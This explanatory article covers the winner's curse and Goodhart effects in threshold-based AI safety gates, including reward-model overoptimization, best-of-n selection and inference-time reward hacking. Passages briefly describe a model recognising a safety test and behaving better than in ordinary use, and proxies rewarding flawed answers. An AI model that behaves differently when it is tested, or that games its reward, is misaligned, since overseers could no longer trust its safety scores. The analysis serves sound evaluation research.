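# The winner's curse in threshold-based safety acceptance gates

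## What a safety gate does and why passing one biases the score

A safety gate is a rule that accepts or rejects something based on a measured score. The item may be a chatbot's answer, a robot's next action, a new model awaiting release, or a change that an AI system proposes to make to itself. Most gates use a threshold fixed in advance and accept every item that reaches it. Others score several candidates and accept the highest. Either way, luck plays some part in the score, and the items that get through have usually had more good luck than the items that don't. On average, they are therefore worse than their scores suggest, an effect called the winner's curse.

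For example, a developer might release a language model only if it scores at least 80 on a safety test of 100 questions, with one point for each safe response. The score is the number the gate uses. The true value is what the developer wants the score to measure, which here is the percentage of safe responses the model would give to an unlimited number of new questions of the same kind. Noise is the part of the score that would change if the developer measured the same model again from scratch.

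Now suppose the developer tests five models that all have a true value of 76, so none of them deserves to pass. With 100 questions, their scores will vary around 76 by chance alone, with a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. A typical set of results would be 71, 74, 76, 77 and 82. The developer releases the model that scored 82, believing it is the safest of the five and two points above the standard. But it is exactly as safe as the other four, and it would fail on a new set of 100 questions about four times in five.

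Over many repetitions, each of these models averages 76, so the score is statistically unbiased. But each model has a 21 percent chance of reaching 80 and passing on a given try, and passing scores average 81.8. A developer who acts only on passing scores therefore uses scores that are, on average, nearly six points too high. If the developer tests five such models, there is a 69 percent chance that at least one will pass.

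Releasing the fifth model is a false acceptance, which means the gate has accepted an item whose true value fails the standard. The gap of nearly six points is the overstatement, which is score minus true value, averaged over accepted items. Overstatement can occur without a false acceptance. A model with a true value of 85 meets the standard and scores at least 80 in about 93 percent of tests, yet its passing scores are still about half a point too high on average because the gate discards the scores below 80.

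### Noise and systematic error

The same model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls prediction noise. Data noise arises because the test contains only a finite sample of the possible questions, and some samples happen to suit a model better than others. A developer who doubts a pass can rerun the same 100 questions to get a new set of answers, but needs new questions to find out whether the original ones happened to suit the model.

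A systematic error repeats on every measurement of the item, even when the questions are new. If a model recognises a safety test and behaves better than it would in ordinary use, a thousand new tests will tend to produce scores that are too high, and their average will be very precise but still wrong. The term "true value" therefore fits safety gates imperfectly. Decision analysts use it for the value they would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. A safety gate is ultimately meant to assess how the model behaves in use, and unlimited testing would reveal that only if the test had no systematic error.

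*Evaluation of measurement data* (OIML, 2012), the International Organization of Legal Metrology's standard guide to accept-or-reject decisions in measurement, counts an item as conforming if its true value lies within the permitted limits. ISO/IEC (2012), in its summary of the same guide, calls the risk of accepting a non-conforming item the consumer's risk and the risk of rejecting a conforming one the producer's risk. The guide assumes that the people measuring have already corrected for every significant systematic effect they know of. That is reasonable for a voltmeter but harder to justify for a language model, and the simplest statistics of the winner's curse rely on the same assumption. A systematic error that is the same for every model shifts all the scores equally, but if it is larger for some models than for others, the gate favours the models with the largest error, just as it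 favours the lucky ones, and retesting won't reveal it.

### Oil leases and the name

The term "winner's curse" comes from the oil business. Atlantic Richfield (Arco) once bought everything it bid on at a sale and then had budget trouble for a couple of years. According to *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, in the magazine *AAPG Explorer*, Arco employees Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell had the job of preventing a repeat, and they coined the term in a 1971 article on competitive bidding.

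*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) explains the reasoning with an example in which several companies bid for the drilling rights to one tract, which is worth the same to all of them. Each company's experts estimate that value, and the estimates are right on average but vary a great deal. The companies with the highest estimates tend to bid the most, so the winner's experts are likely to have guessed too high. The winner may then lose money or merely earn less than it expected.

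The evidence that this happened to the oil companies is mixed. Thaler reports one study of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico, sold between 1954 and 1969, which found an average loss of $192,128 per lease in present value, with only 22 percent of the leases profitable. A second study of the same sales made different assumptions about prices and discount rates and found that the firms would have made money. Even so, 12 of the 18 firms and consortiums in that study would have done better by bidding less. The classroom evidence is clearer. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 auctions in which business students bid on jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01.

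Economists disagree about what "winner's curse" should cover. In their encyclopedia entry *Winner's Curse*, Kagel and Levin reserve the term for bidders who fail to allow for the effect: "you win, you lose money, and you curse." They complain that many theorists use it for the statistical gap itself, which exists whether or not anyone allows for it. The theorists' usage is more convenient for safety gates, because the gap exists for any noisy gate and the interesting question is how people respond to it.

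### Regression to the mean and the optimizer's curse

Regression to the mean is an older and broader idea. Francis Galton described it in the 1880s after noticing that the children of very tall parents are tall, but on average shorter than their parents. When luck affects a measurement, items that score far from the average the first time tend to score closer to it the second time. This applies to low scores as well as high ones. In the example above, the four models that failed averaged 74.5, and their expected average on a fresh test is 76, so they would seem to improve even though nobody had changed them. The winner's curse is the same effect when people look only at the items that passed.

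The optimizer's curse is that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to get less than they expected. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named it in a 2006 article. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the article's central example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate is unbiased, with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker on average expects 0.85 and gets zero. The average disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With thirty, it is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook figure cited in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

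The general argument holds even when the options differ in true value and the estimates don't follow a bell curve. The estimate for the chosen option is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and the estimate for the truly best option is right on average. The chosen option can't be worth more than the truly best one. So the winning estimate must on average be too high, or at least not too low.

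The average disappointment is greatest when the three options have equal true values. It falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart, because the truly best option is then nearly always chosen. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued after a reader found an error in their simulation. The original article reported 0.22 and 0.00, which considerably understated the curse.

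Picking the option with the highest estimate can be a good decision even when that estimate is too optimistic, as the blog post *The optimizer's curse* points out. If the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the highest one is still the best choice. If some are noisier than others, the choice itself can be wrong. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten boxes of gold coins. One holds 50 coins and has an accurate label. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels are off by the difference between two twenty-sided dice. In the commenter's draw, one of the nine was labelled 60, so anyone who went by the labels would have taken it over the box with 50.

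*The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes the bias that arises with a fixed threshold, such as a safety gate's. The winner's curse proper requires rival bidders and the optimizer's curse requires several options, but the satisficer's curse arises whenever someone accepts an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. Marks regards it as the most general of the three, which seems right, since being the best of a group amounts to clearing a threshold set by the runner-up.

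A safety gate can bias the score even when there is only one candidate, whereas picking the best of a single option does not. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a single proposed change that makes a system worse by one standard deviation of the measurement noise, and a rule that keeps the change if it measures as any improvement. The change passes about 16 percent of the time, and when it does, its measured effect is too favourable by about 1.53 standard deviations on average.

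Picking the best of thirty models produces a larger overstatement than picking the best of three. With a fixed threshold, testing thirty models of the same kind instead of three doesn't change the average overstatement per accepted model, but more bad models pass.

Errors shared across models also affect the two kinds of gate differently. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the chosen estimate is too high on average, but if the errors always coincide, the chosen estimate is right on average. Shared errors don't remove the bias at a threshold gate. When the questions happen to be easy for every model, a whole batch of models passes together, and all of their scores are too high.

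Genetics provides a large real-world example of the threshold version. Researchers scan the genome for variants associated with a trait and report those that clear a strict statistical threshold. Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, collected 1,652 such findings from 100 papers. The reported effect sizes predicted that 90.7 percent would replicate in a second sample, but 48 percent did. Correcting for the threshold lowered the prediction to 53.8 percent, which still left part of the shortfall unexplained. In the 39 papers that reported their sample sizes properly and used people of similar ancestry in both samples, the corrected prediction was 458 successful replications and the actual number was 457.

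### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four variants, starting from a threshold gate in which a regulator permits whatever scores at least some value c on a metric.

- Regressional: the metric equals the goal plus noise, so choosing high scores also means choosing favourable noise. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental variant and say that nobody can avoid it.
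- Extremal: the metric tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at extreme scores, as when the wind exceeds what a wind gauge can handle.
- Causal: someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between metric and goal. A teacher who changes the grades has not taught anyone anything.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the metric.

The regressional variant is the winner's curse under another name, and it may not belong under Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relation between metric and goal, but *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this relation continues to hold in the regressional variant. The objection looks correct. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, a higher score still predicts a higher true value, but the increase is smaller than the score implies. The other three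 variants are closer to what people usually fear from Goodhart's law, and they can also produce systematic error. For example, a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test is an adversarial case.

### Three questions for any gate

There are three separate questions to ask about any gate: how overstated the scores of the accepted items are, how many of those items fail the standard, and whether selecting on the score makes true quality better or worse than accepting items at random would. A gate can have a problem in one of these areas without having one in the others.

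For the five equally good models, the selected score is nearly six points too high, all of it due to error, and selection does not find a better model because the models do not differ in quality. When candidates do differ, selection usually helps, even though the accepted items' scores are too high. It can also do harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a metric that equals the goal plus an error, with no adversary and no intervention. If the errors follow a bell curve, the paper finds only a weak form of Goodhart's law. If very large errors are common enough (specifically, if the errors have a power-law tail thicker than the goal's), then among the top scores a higher score goes with a lower true value, and raising the threshold can make the accepted items worse.

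## How far accepted items fall short of their scores

The overstatement depends on how noisy the score is, how strict the gate is and how good the candidates are to begin with. The usual calculation assumes that true values and noise follow bell curves (normal distributions) and are independent, so good items are no luckier than bad ones. Real gates fit these assumptions only roughly, but the assumptions give exact formulas and make it fairly easy to see which conclusions still hold when the noise behaves differently.

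### The normal model

Suppose the true values in a pool have mean m and standard deviation t, and the noise has mean zero and standard deviation s. The gate accepts every item that scores above c. For example, a developer might test a large pool of models where m = 70, t = 6 and s = 8, and accept those that score above 80, which is also the standard a model is supposed to meet.

The variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a variance of 36 + 64 = 100 and a standard deviation, or total spread, of 10. Reliability is the share of that variance that comes from differences in true value:

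reliability = t² / (t² + s²) = 36 / 100 = 0.36

The threshold lies one total spread above the mean score, so the standardised distance, z, is 1. About 15.9 percent of a bell curve lies more than one standard deviation above its mean, so about 16 percent of the models pass.

The average passing score depends on the normal hazard, h(z), which is the height of the standard bell curve at z divided by the area under the curve beyond z. It equals the average position of everything beyond z, because the slope of the curve at any point u is −u times its height, so adding up u times the height from z onwards gives the height at z. At z = 1 the hazard is 0.242 / 0.159, or 1.525, so the accepted models score 70 + 10 × 1.525 = 85.3 on average.

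Their true values are lower, because only part of a high score reflects quality. In the normal model, the expected true value of an item is

expected true value = m + reliability × (score − m)

A model that scores 90 is 20 points above the pool's mean, but its expected true value is only 7.2 points above it, at 77.2. The accepted models score 15.3 points above the mean, so their true values average 70 + 0.36 × 15.3 = 75.5. Subtracting this from the mean score gives the overstatement:

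overstatement = (1 − reliability) × total spread × h(z) = 0.64 × 10 × 1.525 = 9.8

On average, the accepted models score more than five points above the standard of 80, but their true values are 4.5 points below it. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) gives a formula for the distribution of true values among accepted items, which can also be used to calculate the number of false acceptances. Out of 1,000 models, about 159 pass, and 129 of those, or roughly four in five, have a true value below 80. The gate also rejects 18 of the 48 models that do meet the standard.

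*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* points out that animal and plant breeders have long used the same arithmetic. According to the breeder's equation, the offspring of selected parents exceed the average by the parents' advantage multiplied by heritability, which corresponds to reliability. For a gate that keeps the best of a group of k, the paper replaces the hazard with the average value of the highest of k draws from a standard bell curve. For ten draws that is 1.54, so picking the best of ten models from this pool would produce almost the same overstatement as the threshold of 80.

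The gate is still useful, because the models it accepts have an average true value of 75.5, compared with 69.0 for those it rejects. The rejected models' scores average 67.1, so their true values are somewhat higher than their scores on average. In the normal model, a higher score always means a higher expected true value, so a developer choosing between an accepted and a rejected model should take the accepted one. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that this relationship between score and expected true value holds for any distribution of true values over a limited range, if the noise is independent and its density is log-concave, which roughly means that large errors become rare at least as fast as under an exponential curve.

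### One item at a time

Often there is no pool, and the developer just wants to know how much to trust one model's pass. If the model's true value is v, the average noise in its passing scores is s × h((c − v) / s). The hazard h is multiplied only by the noise's standard deviation s, because the model's true value is fixed.

A model whose true score is exactly at the threshold passes half the time, and its passing scores are too high by 0.80 s on average, or 6.4 points with s = 8. A model at 72 is one s below the threshold, like the harmful change to a system described earlier, and its passing scores are 1.53 s, or 12.2 points, too high on average. A model at 64, two s below, passes about 2 percent of the time, with scores that average 19 points too high. For a model at 88, the average excess is only 2.3 points, because the gate discards few of its scores.

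Passing scores therefore hardly distinguish good models from bad ones. They average 83.0 for the model with a true score of 64, 84.2 for the one at 72 and 86.4 for the one at 80. A 16-point difference in true score between the best and worst models produces only a 3.4-point difference in average passing score. The developer learns more from how often a model passes than from its passing scores.

### What makes the overstatement larger

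The table changes one feature of the example at a time. The last column gives the share of accepted models whose true value is below 80.

| Gate | Share that passes | Mean score of accepted | Mean true value of accepted | Overstatement | Accepted but below 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 15.9% | 85.3 | 75.5 | 9.8 | 81% |
| Noise halved (s = 4) | 8.3% | 83.3 | 79.2 | 4.1 | 59% |
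| Threshold raised to 90 | 2.3% | 93.7 | 78.5 | 15.2 | 62% |
| Pool mean lowered to 60 | 2.3% | 83.7 | 68.5 | 15.2 | 99% |

Halving the noise more than halves the overstatement. If the only noise comes from the limited number of questions, halving it takes four times as many questions. Even then, most of the accepted models have true scores below 80, because so few models in the pool have true scores above it.

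Raising the threshold to 90 makes the overstatement much worse and the accepted models better. This is less strange than it sounds. A stricter gate selects harder for both quality and luck, and with a reliability of 0.36 it gets more luck than quality, but it does get some of both. So a large overstatement is not in itself a sign of a bad gate. It is a reason not to believe the scores. (A model's expected true value reaches 80 only when its score is about 98, so a gate meant to ensure that standard needs a threshold well above it.)

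Lowering the pool's mean to 60 produces the same overstatement as raising the threshold to 90, since both put the threshold 20 points above the mean. But the accepted models are ten points worse, and nearly all of them fail the standard. When the base rate is so low that hardly any candidates deserve to pass, nearly every pass is due to luck. This can't be seen from the accepted models' scores, which average 83.7, close to the 85.3 of the original example.

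### When more noise seems to give better items

Lu and Smits show that a noisier gate may or may not accept worse items, depending on whether it accepts a fixed share of the pool or uses a fixed threshold.

If the developer accepts a fixed share of the pool, less noise makes the accepted items at least as good, as one would expect. The share of them above any given true value is at least as high. The proof assumes only that the noise shrinks in proportion, and doesn't require normal distributions or noise that is independent of true value. In the example, the top 15.9 percent of the pool has a mean true value of 75.5 with s = 8, 77.6 with s = 4 and 79.2 with no noise.

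With a fixed threshold, more noise can raise the mean true value of the accepted items. In the normal model with independent noise, this happens if more than 79.95 percent of the pool would pass without noise. As noise increases, the mean rises until the pass rate has fallen to that level, then declines.

If the developer in the example lowers both the standard and the threshold to 62, 909 of every 1,000 models would pass without noise, with a mean true value of 71.1. With s = 8, only 788 pass, and their mean true value is 71.3. The noisy gate still does worse, because it rejects about 155 models that meet the standard and accepts about 34 that don't. The mean rises because most of the wrongly rejected models are only slightly above 62, and removing them raises the mean of the rest.

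Lu and Smits therefore prefer a measure they call selection loss. It counts every wrong acceptance and rejection, weighting each by how far the item's true value is from the threshold. Selection loss never falls as noise increases, whatever the distributions. In the example with a threshold of 62, it rises from zero to about 0.9 points per model in the pool.

The rise in the mean is small here, and a developer could easily miss it. The more serious problem arises when comparing gates. A gate that checks a chatbot's answers may well pass more than 80 percent of them, and someone who compared two such gates by the average quality of the answers they pass could choose the noisier one. This mistake is even easier to make if the errors are positively correlated with true value, because the mean can then start to rise whenever more than half the pool would pass without noise.

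### When very large errors are too common

The assumption that noise is normally distributed matters most at high scores. Suppose two models have true values of 70 and 80 on a scale with no upper limit. To score 100, the worse model needs an error of 30 points and the better one an error of 20. With normal noise and s = 8, the better model is about 50 times as likely to get that score. At a score of 150, it is more than 100,000 times as likely. So extreme scores are excellent evidence of quality, even though they greatly exaggerate it.

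If large errors instead become rarer at a constant exponential rate, as in the Laplace distribution, the better model's advantage stays the same however high the score. With the same standard deviation of 8, it is about 5.9 times as likely to produce a score of 100, 150 or 1,000. If the frequency of large errors falls only with the fourth power of their size, the advantage shrinks as the score rises, and the better model is 5 times as likely to score 100, 1.7 times as likely to score 150 and 1.04 times as likely to score 1,000. A score of 1,000 almost certainly came from a very large error, which both models are about equally likely to produce.

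*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a threshold gate can end up doing no better than random choice as its threshold rises. The theorem assumes that the score is the true value plus an independent error, and that the error is heavy-tailed, which roughly means that extreme errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. (The exact condition is slightly stronger and requires that when the sum of two such errors is very large, a single huge error is nearly always responsible.) The theorem also assumes that extreme true values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. Under these assumptions, as the threshold rises without limit, the mean true value of the accepted items approaches the mean of the whole pool.

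The proof shows that an item that clears a very high threshold most likely has an ordinary true value and an enormous error. Enormous errors are much more common than enormous true values, and with heavy tails, one enormous error is more likely than a fairly high true value combined with a fairly large error. Among items with enormous errors, a few points of true value make almost no difference to the chance of passing, so the accepted items have true values similar to those in the pool they came from.

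Kwa and colleagues also prove the opposite result for errors whose probability falls faster than any exponential curve at the extremes. If true values have no upper limit, the mean true value of accepted items grows without limit as the threshold rises. Gui and colleagues cover true values that do have an upper limit. With normal errors, the highest-scoring items approach the best possible true value. With Laplace errors, they level off between the pool's mean and the best value, and with heavy-tailed errors they return to the mean.

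Selecting for higher scores can help at first and then hurt. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds that under power-law errors, the highest scores go to worse items. This happens because a bad item needs a larger error than a good one to reach the threshold, and under a power law, the larger the error has to be, the further it tends to overshoot. The bad items that pass therefore tend to pass by more. With exponential errors, every item that needs an error to pass overshoots by the same amount on average, and among high enough scores the correlation between score and true value is exactly zero.

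The paper gives a rough rule for power-law errors. If the correlation between score and true value across the whole pool is 0.9, accepting less than the top 49 percent may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. These figures depend heavily on the distributions. When the true values also follow a power law, the harm can begin at a much stricter cutoff, which in one of the paper's simulations was about the top one in four million.

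Kwa and colleagues ran simulations in which they kept the highest-scoring item out of up to 65,536. In most cases, the standard deviation of the true values was twice that of the errors. In five of the six combinations with moderately heavy-tailed errors, the selected item's true value began to decline once they were choosing from around 100 to 1,000 items. In the sixth, it peaked much later, near the 65,536-item limit. When the errors followed the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, selection never noticeably helped.

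A gate that accepts one item in six is far from these extremes, but its scores may not show whether stricter selection would cause problems. Gui and colleagues point out that a rare heavy-tailed source of error can leave the results of moderate selection almost unchanged and still ruin those of extreme selection. For example, a flaw confined to the top thousandth of scores becomes visible only when someone chooses the best of about a thousand candidates.

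So outside the normal model, a stricter gate is not necessarily better. Heinsalu reaches a similar conclusion about screening in general in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening* (2019). For example, a journal editor who lowers the referee rating required for acceptance may accept better papers overall, if somewhat lower ratings indicate better papers than the very top ratings do.

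### The tails of real reward models

Whether any of this applies to AI systems depends on how their scoring errors are distributed. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models (models trained to score a chatbot's answers), Starling 7B-alpha and a small one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write), and then used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat.

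Pythia's scores on random text looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's on the chatbot's text. Starling's scores on random text had heavier tails than a normal distribution, but the plots were consistent with either light or heavy tails. Since random tokens look nothing like what a chatbot writes, the researchers gave more weight to the chatbot's text and concluded that Starling's scores are probably light-tailed on that kind of text.

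Random sampling rarely turns up extreme cases, so the study also used an automated search to find token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, above the average of about 0.33 for the chatbot's normal output but far below the scores that would suggest a heavy tail. The search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it can't rule out higher scores.

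These are tails of scores, not errors. Light-tailed scores suggest that errors are light-tailed too, since a huge error would normally produce a huge score, but they don't prove it. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists reward-model scores among the places where heavy tails arise, though the heavy-tailed rewards in its controlled experiments were artificial.

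*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the tail of the scores separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. Its scores have a fixed maximum, and a heavy tail there means that many answers score close to it. The results for Pythia and Starling use "heavy" in a different sense, so the findings don't contradict each other. The range across prompts still suggests that a single estimate for a reward model can hide large differences.

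In experiments with reward models, researchers have seen true quality fall under extreme selection. Quality should keep improving if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, and that the answers a reward model overrates most may be bad in ways it does not detect.

### When the error depends on the true value

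Selecting for high scores can backfire even when every error follows a bell curve, if the size of the errors depends on the true value. Gui and colleagues consider normal noise that is unbiased for every item but larger for some true values than for others. At extreme scores, the size of the noise matters more than the true value, so the top-scoring items are those with the noisiest scores. If those are the bad items, extreme selection is worse than picking at random. This could happen with a safety score if the scorer had seen few truly dangerous items and scored them erratically. In one of their simulations where selection eventually backfired, the score still ranked items fairly well, with a rank accuracy of 0.83.

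Kwa and colleagues give a similar example, in which true values follow a standard bell curve and only items with true values between −1 and 1 have any noise. The best items have perfectly accurate scores, but mediocre items with lucky scores outnumber them among accepted items when the threshold is high. As the threshold rises, the mean true value of accepted items tends to 1, the top of the noisy range, as the theorem of Gui and colleagues for normal noise implies. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but their point holds either way, because the mean would grow without limit if the noise were independent of true value.

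When errors have heavy tails, the mean true value of accepted items can fall without limit as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* constructs a case where this happens because extreme errors are slightly more common for worse items, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance for every item. A developer who checked the error's mean and variance at every level of quality would not detect the problem.

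Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, follow up on that paper without assuming that true value and error are independent. They first consider the case where the two are correlated and each follows a bell curve. If true values vary more than errors do, the mean true value of accepted items keeps rising with the threshold. They call this case benign for that reason, although the correlation between score and true value among accepted items still falls towards zero.

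The models in the worked example don't meet the condition about variance, because their noise (s = 8) varies more than their true values (t = 6). If the errors in that pool had a correlation with true value below −0.75, a higher score would predict a worse model, and the gate would do worse than random choice even without heavy tails. Such errors would be partly systematic, though, because worse models would get more favourable errors on average, and that part of the error would repeat every time someone tested the same model.

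Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed example in which large errors occur mainly in items with low true values. As the threshold rises, the mean true value of accepted items falls to the lowest possible value instead of returning to the pool's average. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because very large errors are then rarer and each is a stronger sign of a bad item. With independent errors, by contrast, a lighter tail is safer. This single constructed example shows only that tail measurements alone are not enough to determine whether a gate is safe.

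A more direct check is to collect items whose true value is known and see how good the highest-scoring ones are. Gui and colleagues did this for 13 reward models on five tasks, using 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were at least as good as the average answer. They were worse in the other six, all of which involved writing code.

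## Choosing the best of many answers with a reward model

A developer can improve a chatbot's answers without retraining it by drawing several answers to the same prompt, scoring each with a reward model and showing the user the highest-scoring one. This is called best-of-n, where n is the number of answers. Some robots choose between possible actions in the same way. To be chosen, an answer must beat the runner-up's score, and this threshold rises with n. On average, the winner outscores 80 percent of the chatbot's answers to that prompt when n is 4, 94 percent when n is 16 and 99.9 percent when n is 1,000.

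If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 4 averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, as in the optimizer's curse example. The highest of 16 averages 1.77, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.24.

Only part of this gain is real. The table compares the winner with a single answer drawn at random, using the same total spread of 10 and reliability of 0.36 as the earlier pool of models.

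| Answers drawn | Average gain in score | Average gain in true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 17.7 | 6.4 | 11.3 |
| 1,000 | 32.4 | 11.7 | 20.7 |

However many answers a developer draws, 36 percent of the apparent gain is real. A developer who draws 1,000 answers therefore sees a larger gap between the chosen answer's score and its true quality than one who draws four, but still gets a better answer. Independent normal noise cannot make true quality fall as n rises, because the true gain grows in proportion to the apparent gain. True quality falls only for one of the reasons described earlier, such as heavy-tailed errors or errors that depend on the answer's quality.

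What counts as noise is less obvious here. A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so scoring it again gives no new information. But a second reward model, trained on other examples or from a different random starting point, would make somewhat different errors, so a fresh measurement requires training another reward model. Some errors are systematic and would recur even in the new model, such as favoring long answers because the people who rated the training examples tended to prefer them.

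### An experiment with a stand-in for human judgement

Measuring the gap between score and true quality takes many true ratings, and human ratings are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then ran best-of-n with each proxy and looked up the gold scores of the winning answers.

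As n increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted both against d, a measure of how far best-of-n moves the chatbot's output away from what it would normally write. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) For best-of-n, d depends only on n:

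d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

This gives 0.80 for 4 answers, 1.35 for 16 and 2.43 for 1,000. With the base model's average gold score set to zero, the gold scores closely followed the curve

gold score = d × (α − βd)

where α is the initial slope and β determines how quickly the gains wear off. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it on n up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If the gold score peaked at 16 answers, for instance, best-of-n would be no better than a single random answer by about n = 4,200.

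The normal model predicts the linear part of the formula. The expected maximum of n normal draws is nearly proportional to d, at 1.29 times d for 4 answers and 1.33 times d for 1,000. If independent normal noise were the only problem, both scores would therefore rise almost linearly with d, with the gold score rising less steeply. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart, which is the winner's curse. The term α measures the real part of the gain.

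They point out that regressional Goodhart can't explain the fall, and attribute the β term mainly to extremal Goodhart. As n grows, the winning answers become less like those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The size of the regressional part is also only approximate, because a straight line fit the proxy scores rather poorly.

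Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell less under heavy selection. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from best-of-n than one with 1.2 billion. The two had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance.

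The gold model always labelled the answer it scored higher as the better one, whereas human raters often disagree with each other. The experiment also leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people want, which could make the problem worse in practice.

### Whether the fall is inevitable

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define the hacking threshold as the largest setting of a selection method before expected true quality starts to fall, even though the proxy score and the distance from the base model keep increasing. For best-of-n, the setting is n.

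The paper's Theorem 1, called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", states only that expected true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or has a single turning point. This allows four shapes: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. The theorem therefore doesn't show that quality must eventually fall, although the paper describes the familiar rise and fall as "inevitable" for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n.

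How the true quality of the chosen answer changes with n, the number of answers sampled, depends on how proxy score and true quality are related. We can rank all of a chatbot's possible answers to a prompt by proxy score and plot their true quality against their percentile. Increasing n changes the expected quality of the highest-scoring answer by a weighted sum of the slopes of this plot. As n grows, the weights move towards the top percentiles, until only the slope at the very top matters. If the highest-scoring answers are worse than those just below them, quality eventually falls.

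The claim about a single turning point is also too strong. Suppose that answers between the 50th and 80th percentiles are good, as are those above the 99th, and all others are bad. A random answer is good 31 percent of the time. The best of 3 is good 42 percent of the time, the best of 16 only 18 percent and the best of 100 63 percent, so quality rises, falls and rises again. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The conclusion holds if the plot of quality against percentile has at most one turning point. That may well be common, but a developer would have to check.

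Khalaf and colleagues also offer a method, HedgeTune, for finding the threshold. The developer first collects answers that have both a proxy score and a true rating, perhaps from a judge too expensive to use every day. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves for the n at which expected true quality stops rising.

It can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). When λ = 0, all n answers are equally likely to be picked, and as λ increases, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Lowering λ therefore weakens the selection without changing the number of answers.

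In one experiment, the researchers used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy score equal to true quality except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5 percent, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10 percent higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n when choosing among around 50 or more answers. The researchers built the expected form of the problem into the experiment, so the result shows that the method works under that condition.

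A more realistic experiment followed Gao and colleagues' design, using small trained proxies and 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When true quality rose and then fell, HedgeTune found the peak, and tuned soft best-of-n reached it without declining afterwards. If a proxy conflicts with true quality throughout, the best setting is λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

The main drawback of HedgeTune is that it needs true ratings, which a reward model is supposed to replace. However, HedgeTune needs them only once. It also picks the setting that looks best among many on one sample of answers, so the measured quality of that setting is subject to the optimizer's curse.

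### Good judges that choose badly

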